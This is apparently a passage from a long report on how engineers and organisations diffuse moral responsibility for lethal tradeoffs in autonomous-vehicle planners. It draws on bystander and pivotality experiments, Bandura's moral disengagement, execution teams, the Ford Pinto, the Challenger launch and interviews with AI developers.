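Machines can also change how people treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado (2023) had 300 people drive small robot cars by remote control towards each other on a track where one driver in each pair had to give way. People gave way more often with automatic braking, but with automatic steering they never settled into taking turns, and this effect persisted after the researchers switched the system off. The steering system had taken over the part of the task in which people normally learn to be considerate. In a later experiment with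 240 people, *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism* (Shirado, 2025) compared physical robot cars with virtual ones. The more realistic setting encouraged people to return favours, but AI assistance undid this.

All these people were using a machine rather than building one, so the findings on the cadets apply better to an officer using targeting software than to the programmer who set its threshold. But an engineer who approves weights proposed by an optimiser is in much the same position as the cadets, and might well feel less responsible than one who chose the weights alone.

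### Why people avoid explicit tradeoffs

Vague instructions are attractive partly because other people punish those who write explicit ones. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied this reaction in experiments on what he called taboo tradeoffs, which set something people regard as sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. A tragic tradeoff sets two sacred things against each other.

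In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and his colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator. In the taboo version, he could pay for a transplant to save a five-year-old boy or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. In the tragic version, two boys needed the same organ. Some participants read that the administrator had found the decision easy, and others read that he had agonised over it.

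People thought worse of an administrator who agonised over choosing between Johnny and the money, even if he saved Johnny in the end, but better of one who took his time choosing between two boys. Those who had read about the taboo choice, between Johnny and the money, were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign afterwards, as if considering it had made them feel morally tainted. The money could have saved other patients, so the taboo choice might also have been a tragic one, between lives, though few participants seem to have seen it that way.

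Setting a ratio between passengers' risk and pedestrians' risk is a tragic tradeoff, and people should respect an engineer who thinks hard about it. But many of the tradeoffs in a car's planner are taboo, because the planner also balances safety against journey time and comfort. A car that gave time and comfort no weight would hardly move, so nobody could use it. An engineer who openly works out how much risk is acceptable to save a minute is doing the job carefully, but might look to an outsider like the administrator who hesitated over Johnny.

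A Mercedes-Benz manager gave an explicit answer in October 2016, and it was badly received. Christoph von Hugo, who was responsible for the company's driver-assistance and active safety systems, told *Car and Driver* at the Paris motor show that if its future self-driving cars could be sure of saving only one person, they should "save the one in the car." He argued that a car has some control over what happens to its occupants, but if it sacrifices them to spare people outside, it can't know what will happen to those people next. He added that nearly all the engineering effort went into avoiding such situations.

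Newspapers reported that Mercedes cars would run over children to protect their owners. Daimler, the parent company, then denied having decided in favour of occupants and said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives.

Von Hugo had described a choice between lives, which is tragic in Tetlock's sense. Many readers probably saw a luxury carmaker putting paying customers ahead of strangers, which brings money into the choice. Some of the criticism was fair, because uncertainty about the people outside the car doesn't justify ignoring them. But Daimler's answer was less informative than von Hugo's, because a planner needs weights whether or not anyone is entitled to choose them. Years later, one of the Basel interviewees had heard from several companies that occupants come first, so carmakers may have kept this priority after they became unwilling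 to state it in public.

If companies learn from such episodes to avoid explicit numbers, they will rely on training data and broad goals, the kinds of instruction with which people in the die-roll experiments cheated most. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of what the machine will do. That is sensible advice for vehicle software too, although an engineer who follows it gives critics a number to attack.

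### From small stakes to lives

Low stakes are the most obvious weakness of the games, but perhaps not the worst. In *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), Johannes Abeler and colleagues pooled 90 die-roll-type experiments and found that larger rewards hardly changed how much people lied. The results might therefore hold for more than 25 cents, though not necessarily for a choice that could kill someone.

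A bigger problem is that the games tempted people to lie for money, as the cheats in the die-roll game did. Anna gained nothing from a ratio of 0.25 rather than 0.30, and she had no true number to misreport. The experiment is closer to the situation of an engineer who is under pressure to show that a car is ready and can choose which test drives to count, so it is more relevant to honesty in testing than to fairness in setting weights.

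Participants in the vehicle games also programmed cars for themselves, while an engineer programs cars for thousands of strangers. De Melo pointed out in 2019 that governments, manufacturers and the people who control the machines, whose interests compete, are likely to share such decisions in practice.

A few experiments have asked people to program a car for hypothetical situations in which lives are at stake. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, participants chose whether their car should save its driver or five pedestrians, with their own safety only hypothetically at risk. Most chose the pedestrians, but the choice depended on how likely each side was to be hurt and on what other drivers had done.

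People deciding calmly and well in advance can still favor themselves when they imagine owning the car, as the Moral Machine team's surveys showed. *The Moral Science Behind Self-Driving Cars*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one in which 76 percent of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Yet *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* reports that, on a willingness-to-buy scale that ran up to 100, a car that protected them and their families scored 50 and one that would sacrifice them scored 19. An engineer who doesn't expect to ride in the car may be less biased, but works for a company that has to sell it to people who do.

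Professionals may also behave differently from volunteers, and differently at work than outside it. In *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (2014), Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal asked employees of a large international bank to report coin tosses for money. The bankers were about as honest as anyone else, but they cheated more when the researchers first asked them about their jobs. In 2019 Zoe Rahwan, who later co-led the die-roll study, and her colleagues repeated the experiment with bankers in other parts of the world and did not find the effect. Reminding people of their profession evidently doesn't always have the same effect, and an engineer's conduct at work may depend a good deal on what colleagues treat as normal.

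## How sharing a decision with other people changes behaviour

Colleagues also influence an engineer by sharing the decision. An engineer who notices a fault in a car's software may assume a teammate has already reported it, or may approve a tradeoff weight despite doubts because seven other people are approving it too. Psychologists have studied the first situation since the 1960s, and economists have tested the second more recently. Their volunteers were mostly students, and the closest evidence from professionals comes from prison staff who carry out executions, so applying these findings to engineers is again inference.

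### Bystanders to an emergency

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that witnesses hold back because they know others are watching too. Their experiment was prompted by newspaper reports in 1964 that 38 people had watched a man attack and kill Kitty Genovese in New York without helping her. Later researchers have questioned that account.

In one experiment, university students sat in separate rooms and talked about college life over an intercom. Each student heard one speaker mention being prone to seizures and later begin to choke and beg for help. Every voice except the student's own was a recording. Some students believed that nobody else could hear the seizure, while others believed that one or four other people could.

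| Other people thought to be listening | Students who reported the seizure before the voice cut off | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds |

The groups had only 13, 26 and 13 students, so the percentages are rough. When the experimenter came in, many of the students who had done nothing had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Darley and Latané thought they were still deciding whether to act. Students in the larger groups said that the other listeners had made no difference to them, which is inconsistent with the figures. An engineer's explanation for keeping quiet may be just as unreliable.

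A victim needs only one person to help. If five people each act independently with probability 0.31, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 percent, almost the same as the 85 percent for a lone bystander. But help from a group comes later. After 45 seconds, a lone bystander had about an even chance of having acted, while Darley and Latané calculated that a group of five would have provided no help by then.

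*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 people. The presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect that was weaker in dangerous emergencies. An earlier experiment by Peter Fischer, described in the British Psychological Society's magazine, *The Psychologist*, shows the difference. When a skinny man started to get violent with a woman, 50 percent of participants went to help if they were alone, but only 6 percent did if someone was with them. When the man was large and threatening, the figures were 44 and 40 percent.

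Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?*, examined security camera footage of 219 real street fights and arguments in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in 90.9 percent of the time. On average there were 16 bystanders, and about four of them helped, sometimes only with a calming gesture. Each extra bystander raised the odds that someone would help by about 10 percent. These results refute the idea that a crowd usually fails to help a victim, but they don't refute the laboratory finding, because the footage can't show what any of these people would have done alone.

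A software fault is more like the seizure on the intercom than a street fight. Nobody is visibly in danger, and an engineer who finds that the vision system misses people in yellow raincoats can't easily tell whether someone has already reported it. That would make engineers more likely to wait for each other. But Fischer and colleagues found a weaker effect when the bystanders were not strangers, and engineers who work together can ask each other whether the fault has been reported.

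### Causing harm together

A bystander did not create the danger, and one person who helps can end it, so more bystanders mean more chances that somebody will help. But when a group causes harm together, one person's restraint may achieve nothing. If any member can bring about the harm, each person added to the group is another chance that it will happen.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested this with live mice. They showed each participant a video of mice dying in a gas chamber. The participant could then take 10 euros, in which case a healthy young mouse would die the same way, or take nothing and let the mouse live for about two more years. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46.0 percent took the money.

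Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, each group having eight mice. They chose at the same moment without knowing what the others were doing. Anyone who chose the money received 10 euros, and if even one person did so, all eight mice died. The share who took the money rose to 58.6 percent. Every group contained at least one such person, so all 128 mice died, and the 53 people who turned down the money saved none of them. (The mice were surplus laboratory stock that would have died anyway. The researchers revealed this only afterwards.)

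The rise of about 13 percentage points is barely statistically significant, but a second experiment found a larger one. Participants could keep 10 euros or have 15 euros donated to a children's cancer charity. Among those who decided alone, 39.7 percent kept the money, compared with 58.3 percent in groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation of 120 euros. When the same groups played again, having learned that their donation was gone, the figure rose to 70.8 percent. The share hardly changed among people who decided alone both times.

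Falk and colleagues offer an explanation based on pivotality, the chance that one person's choice changes the outcome. In their model, a person weighs the money against how much they mind the deaths, multiplied by their chance of being pivotal. Someone who thinks that chance is one in two will take the 10 euros unless they mind the deaths more than twice as much as they value the money. At one in ten, they must mind the deaths more than ten times as much to refuse. A person in a group could therefore take the money even if they care about the victims as much as they would when deciding alone.

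Participants' estimates of their influence fit this model. Those who thought their choice was more likely to decide the outcome were much less likely to take the money. Participants also overestimated this likelihood. The median estimate in the mouse experiment was about 10 percent, while the true figure, given how people chose, was about 0.2 percent. The model predicts that if people learned the real odds, nearly everyone would take the money except those who refuse on principle, whom Falk and colleagues put at 13.6 percent. Some people did refuse on principle, since 17.9 percent of those who were certain that their choice could not matter still turned the money down.

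### What one refusal can achieve

How much a refusal matters depends on the rule for combining decisions. Suppose one of eight reviewers refuses a harmful change to a car's planner, and each of the other seven independently approves it with probability 0.5. If one approval is enough, the refusal prevents the harm only when the other seven also refuse, which has a probability of 0.5⁷, or about 0.8 percent. If all eight must approve, the refusal prevents the harm regardless of how the others decide.

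| Rule | Effect of one refusal | Effect of one approval |
|---|---|---|
| One approval is enough | Prevents the harm 0.8% of the time | Always brings about the harm |
| All eight must approve | Always prevents the harm | Lets the harm happen 0.8% of the time |

Requiring every reviewer to approve a change is clearly safer, because any worried reviewer can stop it. But it also gives a hurried reviewer an excuse to approve without reading. If each of the other seven reviewers approves half the time, at least one of them will stop the change 127 times out of 128, so a careless approval seems almost harmless. Bystanders reason the same way, and the reasoning fails when everyone relies on it. If each of the others instead approves 95 percent of what they see, all seven approve about 70 percent of the time (0.95⁷), and a careless approval usually lets the harm through.

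Engineers meet both rules at work. In code review, a colleague reads a change before it enters the product. If any one colleague's approval is enough, an engineer whose change is refused can take it to someone more lenient. Launch sign-off often follows the other rule, and any department can block the launch. No published experiment seems to have compared the two rules among engineers, but the arithmetic suggests that a refusal in code review should block the change until someone answers the objection. It also suggests that each person who signs off should have a particular part to check, so that nobody can assume a colleague has read it.

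People's choices also depend on what others have already done. In another version of the charity experiment, the members of 30 eight-person groups chose one after another, each knowing the earlier choices. About 95 percent kept their money when someone before them had already destroyed the donation, compared with about 32 percent when nobody had. Only two groups saved their donation. An engineer who reviews a tradeoff weight that is already in thousands of cars may feel much like someone choosing after the donation has been destroyed, although the engineer can still get the weight changed.

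By contrast, when a launch approval needs all eight signatures and seven people have already signed, the outcome depends entirely on the last person. That person is in a similar position to the people who decided alone about a mouse, 46 percent of whom took the money.

A company can also make refusal seem futile by replacing whoever refuses. Andrew Fastow, the Enron finance chief who went to prison for his part in the company's fraud, said that if he had objected, "they would have just found another CFO". Falk and colleagues quote him adding that this was no excuse. He may well have been right that he would be replaced, but a company loses time finding a replacement and has to explain the vacancy, so refusing can have some effect even when it doesn't stop the project.

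### Letting someone else be selfish

People can also share a decision by hiring somebody to make it. In three experiments by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (*Self-Interest through Delegation*, 2010), participants repeatedly divided money with a recipient, either themselves or through an agent they hired. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

Nobody in this arrangement has to feel especially selfish, because the person who hires the agent never names a stingy amount and the agent is only serving a client. In the die-roll experiments, by contrast, human agents often refused to cheat. Those agents were explicitly asked to do something dishonest, whereas keeping money in a sharing game breaks no rule. Repetition may also matter, because a client who can choose again can drop a generous agent without giving a reason. In the same way, a manager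 who keeps giving the planner to whichever engineer delivers the smoothest ride could get a riskier car without asking for one.

### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura made shared responsibility part of a broader theory of moral disengagement. He thought that people normally avoid doing wrong because they would condemn themselves for it, but that they can switch off this self-censure. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes eight ways they do this. The examples in the last column below are invented.

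| Mechanism | How it works | What someone at a car company might say |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The harm serves a good cause | "These cars will save lives overall" |
| Euphemistic labelling | A mild name hides the harm | "It's a comfort setting" |
| Advantageous comparison | Something else is worse | "Human drivers kill far more people" |
| Displacement of responsibility | Someone in authority decided | "Management approved the ratio" |
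| Diffusion of responsibility | Everyone did only a small part | "I wrote one function" |
| Disregarding or distorting consequences | The harm is minor, doubtful or out of sight | "That only happens in simulation" |
| Dehumanisation | The victims are less than fully human | "It hit an obstacle" |
| Attribution of blame | The victims brought it on themselves | "He shouldn't have been in the road" |

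In 1975, Bandura and two colleagues published an experiment on two of these mechanisms. Supervisors could punish a team of problem-solvers for poor work with electric shocks. The shocks were fake. Supervisors punished more harshly when they set the punishment jointly than when each was personally responsible. They also punished more harshly when the experimenters had described the team in degrading terms, and most harshly when both conditions applied. Bandura also argued that disengagement is easiest for people in the middle of a hierarchy, who neither make the decision nor carry it out. An engineering manager who passes a target from the executives to a coder is in that position.

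A difficulty with the theory is that some of these statements may be true. A safer car could save lives overall, and Anna's reason for her ratio was a moral justification in Bandura's sense. Geisslinger and colleagues give less weight to the risk to road users who caused the danger, which is also a form of blame. Such a thought becomes an evasion when the person would keep believing it even if it were false. A questionnaire that counts how many of these statements someone accepts can't easily detect that.

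### Execution teams

Firing squads are designed to diffuse responsibility. Several people shoot at once, and often one of them, chosen at random, has a blank cartridge, so nobody can be sure of having killed the prisoner. American prisons that use lethal injection instead divide the work into separate tasks. Bandura's *Moral Disengagement in State Executions* describes a team in which one member straps down the left leg, another the right leg, two more each strap down an arm and part of the torso, and a fifth secures the head.

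As a student, Michael Osofsky began interviewing people who carry out executions. He had completed 246 interviews by the time he graduated from Stanford in 2003, according to the Argentine newspaper La Nación. *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo, 2005) used the eight mechanisms of moral disengagement to compare three groups of staff at prisons in three Southern states.

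Members of the execution teams disengaged the most. They were the most likely to justify executions on moral, social and economic grounds, to deny personal responsibility and to see the prisoners as less than human. Guards who had no part in executions mostly rejected such views. The staff who comforted the families of the victim and the prisoner rejected them even more firmly, although they were also involved in executions. The job a person does at an execution therefore seems to matter, since working near one doesn't by itself explain the difference.

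According to Bandura, some of the support staff became more disengaged as they took part in more executions. He attributed this to their hearing the victims' families describe the murders. Executioners also said the work got easier with repetition, and at least one found this disturbing: "It affected me that it didn't affect me."

Unlike these execution teams, engineers have only a probability that someone will die, not a particular person and a set evening, and no court has ordered the death. They therefore have less to disengage from morally, but are also less able to shift responsibility to an authority.

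### Whether disengagement protects people

Some executioners said they were fairly untroubled, as we would expect if disengagement protected them. One told the researchers that the law justified the killing and that he had never felt pain or sorrow. But the prison's warden, Burl Cain, and Osofsky's father, a psychiatrist who worked there, both took part in the research, so employees might have hesitated to tell either man that they were struggling. Osofsky also told La Nación that team members never really discussed this part of their work, even with each other or their families. They may have had nothing to say, or they may have been hiding something painful, as in the withdrawal that Litz and colleagues consider a step towards moral injury.

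Other accounts are much darker. NPR, the American public broadcaster, spoke to nearly three dozen people who had worked on executions. In the version published by Michigan Public (2022), Jeanne Woodford, who oversaw four executions as warden of San Quentin prison in California, said that "killing a human being is hard. It should be hard." Equal Justice Initiative's *The Death Penalty and Regret* reports that most of those interviewed changed their views on capital punishment. Only one of the officers had received mental health care related to the job, according to the Death Penalty Information Center, so medical records would not show most of any distress they felt.

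These interviews don't refute the 2005 study, because the two probably reached different people. Troubled former employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones, and Equal Justice Initiative opposes the death penalty. Woodford was also a warden. She had to give the order and talk to both families, so it was harder for her to feel that she had played only a small part than it was for the man who fastens a strap. Disengagement may protect some people while they do the job, but no study seems to have followed them long enough to find out.

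There is better evidence that disengagement makes harm easier, because the 1975 experiment changed the conditions and the punishments became harsher. The execution study can't show this, because it compared people who already had different jobs. *Moral Disengagement*, a set of university lecture slides, suggests that people who already think the death penalty is right may be more likely to become executioners. *Researcher Enters Minds Of Death-Row Officers*, in Psychiatric News, makes that more plausible because it reports that most of the 50 staff in Osofsky's early interviews worked on death row by choice. The change among support staff suggests that experience also has an effect, but those who were most uncomfortable may have left after an execution or two.

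The slides cite a study of Americans before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as free of this objection. Moral disengagement rose after the attacks, and the rise was associated with more support for military force. These people had not been selected by their choice of job, but it is still unclear which change came first. They may have disengaged and then supported a war, or supported a war and then found reasons for it. Researchers could do the equivalent with engineers by questioning them before they join a weapons or vehicle project and again after its release, including those who have left by then.

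"Management approved the ratio" is an example of displacement of responsibility, which is on Bandura's list, and before the choice it could stop Anna from examining the ratio properly. After the crash, the same thought could keep her from concluding that she is a killer, because it is the kind of explanation that softens self-blame in Litz and colleagues' model. It would also be true if management did approve the ratio. But if she had relied on it to avoid checking the number, she might later count that among the things she did wrong.

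## How organisations divide responsibility for lethal decisions

Suppose investigators asked Anna's company who had decided that the car should endanger the pedestrian. Anna chose the ratio, but her managers approved it. The managers relied on her simulations, which used injury estimates from a supplier that never knew how the company would weight them. Anna, her managers and the supplier could each sincerely deny having made the decision.

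In 1980 the political philosopher Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands, in an article about government officials. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson preferred to ask what each person contributed, what they knew and whether they could have acted otherwise. He rejected blaming only whoever is in charge, because that lets off the subordinates who shaped the decision. He also rejected blaming the whole group equally, because that treats someone who objected like someone who pushed the decision through. The problem can arise even when everyone does their job conscientiously, so it doesn't depend on people behaving worse in groups, as they did in the experiments with mice and money.

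### Modules, approvals and suppliers

Programmers divide large systems into modules, self-contained parts that one team can change without understanding the rest. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, explain that this lets companies match people's skills to tasks and develop software faster. It also lets someone write an excellent module without knowing what the finished product is for. In a car, the team whose code predicts where pedestrians will walk may never see the code that sets how much weight pedestrians' safety gets.

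When a project goes through layers of approval, the engineers know the details, while the managers who could stop it see a summary. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists responsibility shared between teams and levels of management as one of the conditions under which nobody can be held accountable for harm from AI. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, because a company can name one person who answers for a launch. But that person may know less about the danger than anyone who worked on the system.

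Buying AI from suppliers divides responsibility further. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company may not know about risks in the AI it buys. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from combining different suppliers' parts and appear only when the system is in use.

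The worked example with one pedestrian and four passengers shows how a combination of parts can create a risk. Anna's weights are 1 for total risk and 0.25 for the worst individual risk. Path A, which endangers the pedestrian, always costs 0.125. The cost of path B depends on the supplier's estimate of each passenger's risk:

- at an estimate of 0.029, path B costs 0.116 + 0.00725 = 0.12325
- at an estimate of 0.030, path B costs 0.120 + 0.0075 = 0.1275

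If a routine update raises the estimate from 0.029 to 0.030, the car switches from path B to path A, which puts the pedestrian at risk instead of the passengers. This happens even though no one at the company has changed the ratio, which the supplier's staff have never heard of.

After a death, investigators would have to find that update among many others. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how poor records and divided control create a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each firm can plausibly blame another.

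### The Ford memo

The best-known accusation that a carmaker put a price on its customers' lives concerns the Ford Pinto, a small car that went on sale in 1970. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) alleged that Ford's engineers found before production that rear-end collisions would easily rupture the fuel system, and that top officials built the car anyway because the factory's machinery was already set up for it.

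The accusation became famous largely because of an internal Ford memo on fires caused by leaking fuel. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces its figures:

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided | 180 × $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 × $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 × $700 | $1.5 million |
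| **Total benefit** | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Total cost** | 12.5 million vehicles × $11 | **$137.5 million** |

Ford put the cost at $137 million, nearly three times the benefit. The conclusion depends mostly on the value assigned to a life. If the other figures stay the same, the change breaks even at about $690,000 per death, so valuing a life at three and a half times the figure Ford used would have reversed the conclusion. The 180 deaths amount to roughly one for every 69,000 vehicles.

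In "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz showed that many people had misread the memo as proof that Ford had found it cheaper to let Pinto drivers burn than to fix their cars. According to the trade publication WardsAuto's summary of his findings, the memo concerned American vehicles in general and dealt with rollovers, not rear-end crashes. Ford wrote it for federal regulators, who put a money value on life, and it did not discuss what Ford might have to pay in lawsuits. The litigation blog Overlawyered gives a similar summary. The memo's figures support Schwartz, because their heading refers to a "static rollover test" and they cover 12.5 million vehicles, far more than the number of Pintos.

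Ford's crash tests are better evidence against the company. Gioia (2013), in *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, reports that Ford tested 11 vehicles and that eight had potentially catastrophic fuel tank ruptures. The other three had been given extra protection. Gioia adds that one suitable modification would have cost $11 per car. But that figure also appears in the memo, and his article, first published in 1992, repeats the reading of the memo that Schwartz had corrected.

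It is less clear that anyone decided to sell an unsafe car. Ford developed the Pinto in about 25 months, compared with an industry average of 43. To save time, it started making the production tools before it had finished testing the design, so when testers found the ruptures, moving the tank would have been slow and expensive. *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative* (Lee and Ermann, 1999) uses original documents and interviews to argue that Ford never made a "decision" to market an unsafe vehicle. It presents the car as the routine product of separate departments, influenced by the rest of the industry and its regulators.

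This explains how the car came to be dangerous better than blaming a few villains does. But anyone who knew the test results and had the authority to delay production made a choice by letting it continue, even if nobody in a meeting ever put the question in those terms.

### The recall coordinator

Dennis Gioia joined Ford in 1972 with degrees in engineering and business. He had demonstrated against the Vietnam War, disapproved of how large companies behaved and hoped to change one from the inside. By the summer of 1973 he was coordinating about 100 recall campaigns, more than half of them for safety problems, and could recommend new ones.

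At first he sometimes woke at night wondering whether he had overlooked something that put a stranger at risk. The worry soon faded, and he came to believe that strong feelings would keep him from deciding rationally. He learned to look for failures that happened often or had an obvious cause. The few reports of Pintos catching fire met neither condition. One came with graphic photographs of a burned-out car in which several people had died. It disturbed him, but he filed it without marking it as special.

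Gioia later saw a burned Pinto at a company depot that some employees called the "Chamber of Horrors". He was so revolted that he put the car forward for a possible recall. His colleagues, who hadn't had that experience, wondered why he had raised it. Everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall.

At first, nobody in the recall office knew about the crash tests that Ford had carried out before production. One part of the company knew that the tanks ruptured, and another knew that the cars were catching fire. When the office learned of the tests, it compared the Pinto with other small cars and found it "merely the worst of a bad lot". Gioia voted against a recall again, so it is hard to blame the outcome on missing information alone.

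He explains his behaviour with the psychological concept of a script, a mental routine for recognising a kind of situation and responding to it. He could hardly have handled so many cases without one, but his script had no step for asking whether a decision was right. "I remember no strong ethical overtones to the case whatsoever," he writes. He drove a Pinto at the time and later sold it to his sister, which suggests that he didn't think of it as a deadly car.

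Gioia later became a management scholar who studied scripts, so his explanation of his own conduct also promotes his theory, and he admits that it may look self-serving. The explanation fits the first vote better than the second. By the second vote, the group had clear evidence of danger and explained it away by pointing to competitors, which Bandura would call advantageous comparison. Ford's lawyers had also banned the word "problem" from public use in favour of "condition", a good example of what Bandura calls euphemistic labelling.

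For years after he began teaching the case to business students, Gioia believed he had made the right decision. He later concluded that he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road. Some students call him a charlatan when they learn how he voted, and he writes that this hurts. Litz and colleagues' model of moral injury allows for such a delay, but Gioia describes regret and discomfort rather than lasting impairment.

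### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because rubber-like seals called O-rings had failed. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had objected because they worried about how the forecast cold would affect the seals, but NASA's managers went ahead.

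After the Challenger disaster, a presidential commission blamed flawed decision-making, and its report gave the impression that managers had broken rules and ignored their engineers to keep to a schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to study the launch as a case of misconduct, but NASA's archives changed her mind. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes having access to more than 122,000 pages of documents and finding that several apparent violations had followed NASA's rules. For example, the commission thought that a manager who "waived" a launch constraint had ignored it, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review.

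Vaughan calls what happened the normalisation of deviance. After a flight damaged the O-rings, engineers treated the damage as a possible sign of danger. They analysed it, decided the risk was acceptable and set a limit on how much damage they would tolerate. The next successful flight made that limit a precedent. When more damage appeared, they repeated the process and accepted a little more.

The engineers who opposed the launch had helped to write these assessments. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned of "catastrophe" in a 1985 memo. Unlike Ford, which had avoided alarming words, NASA used this one routinely, as an official category for the failure of more than 700 shuttle parts, so his readers did not take it as the alarm that it seems to be in hindsight.

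Layered approval made things worse. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels. At the lowest level, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the package had shrunk to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes, and the doubts and contradictory data had disappeared. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. Everybody knew that flights were damaging the O-rings, but the people at the top were told of the damage only as a risk that others had already judged acceptable.

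Gioia's colleagues never raised a moral objection. At NASA, the engineers did warn of the danger on the last night, but this contradicted years of their own analysis. One engineer later told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop it, but added, "I'm not of that grade structure or anything."

Vaughan's conclusion that the accident was a mistake rather than misconduct is persuasive about the years leading up to the launch, but less so about the final night. People can follow every rule and still fail to take an objection seriously, and the commission also found that the managers had not told their superiors about the dispute.

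### What AI developers say about responsibility

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who work on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most of them readily admitted that AI could do harm, but they usually thought that dealing with it was the job of someone elsewhere in the supply chain.

Those who made general-purpose tools held their users responsible. One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making machinery, where a customer then turns the pipe into gun barrels, and said "I didn't make the gun." A developer of translation software held that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". The people closest to the victims also assigned responsibility to others. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad to "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects", because programme managers dealt with the customers.

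A researcher who worked on AI for the military came closest to this report's subject. He worried about measurable bias in weapons and wished people discussed it more. He was less concerned about bias in his customers' choice of whom to target, which lay outside his part of the work.

The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman described a similar narrowing of attention in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989). He argued that bureaucracies can get ordinary people to contribute to terrible acts by dividing the work so finely that most of them never see the result. Their superiors judge them on how well they do their task, and this technical responsibility gradually replaces moral responsibility for its consequences. Bauman was explaining a genocide, so the comparison with a software company can only be about how organisations work. Within that limit, it fits the military researcher well, because he was conscientious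 about the part of the weapon he could measure.

People can also step out of their role. One interviewee worked on a general-purpose AI framework. When friends and relatives asked whether his work was getting people killed by drones, he wondered, "how much am I involved in that?" He couldn't simply deny it, because the military did use AI in that way.

Another developer inspected videos that a client had supplied for a project the client called "object tracking". The videos showed garment workers on shifts from six in the morning until nine at night, and the software would have recorded their breaks as time spent doing nothing. She may have been the only one on her team who had watched the footage, which seems to have affected her much as seeing the burned Pinto affected Gioia. Unlike his colleagues, hers shared her reluctance, and the team kept giving the project a low priority until the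 client lost interest.

These interviews are several years old and few of them concern lethal systems, though *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still relies on them to explain how responsibility gets lost between firms. Developers may feel more personally responsible when their systems could physically hurt somebody. Those interviewed for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) did, and one who worked on healthcare AI felt directly responsible for some users' wellbeing, but the developers ultimately placed the main responsibility on the users.

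Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects* describes the doctoral thesis of Tricia Griffin, who argues that AI developers are professionals who make moral decisions in code. In 2022 she interviewed 40 developers and asked 37 of them whether they could pause a project, or withdraw part of a product, while someone investigated a possible harm. Seventeen said they could, 13 said they could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said they could do neither.

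Sixteen of the developers thought people in their position should be able to intervene directly, while 18 thought they should only be able to escalate the matter. Some of the 18 may simply have been cautious, since withdrawing software that people depend on can also cause harm.

Griffin also found that developers often made moral choices without realising it. For instance, they might balance a safety measure against a fairness measure and think of it as tuning the system. Anna could have thought of setting her ratio as tuning, too.

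*Excuses, excuses* (2025) compares this kind of evidence with the excuses that Thompson and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum associated with many hands. It concludes that developers do see themselves as responsible for more than their assigned role, but that they lack a professional community that would examine their choices, and often a workplace that would let them act on their views. The article is a philosophical argument based on existing studies, so it doesn't add a new group of developers to the evidence.

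In *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, Vaast (2025) draws on another of Bauman's ideas, that moral life is full of situations with good arguments for opposing courses of action. Vaast conducted 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023 to learn how they experience this ambivalence and respond to it. A developer may be fully aware of a tradeoff, have the authority to settle it and still not know what to do. Several of the Swiss experts who doubted their own moral judgment were in that position.

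### Three explanations

There are at least three explanations for why capable and mostly decent people let a danger pass, and each leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Cases that fit |
|---|---|---|
| People stop noticing | They feel little unease at the time, and newcomers notice more than experienced staff | Gioia's first vote; NASA's growing tolerance of O-ring damage |
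| People notice but think it is someone else's job | They describe the harm readily when asked, and name another person who should deal with it | Most of Widder and Nafus's interviewees; the developers who placed responsibility on users |
| People notice and lack power | They object, stall or feel strain before anyone is hurt | The night before the Challenger launch; the developers who told Griffin that they could not intervene |

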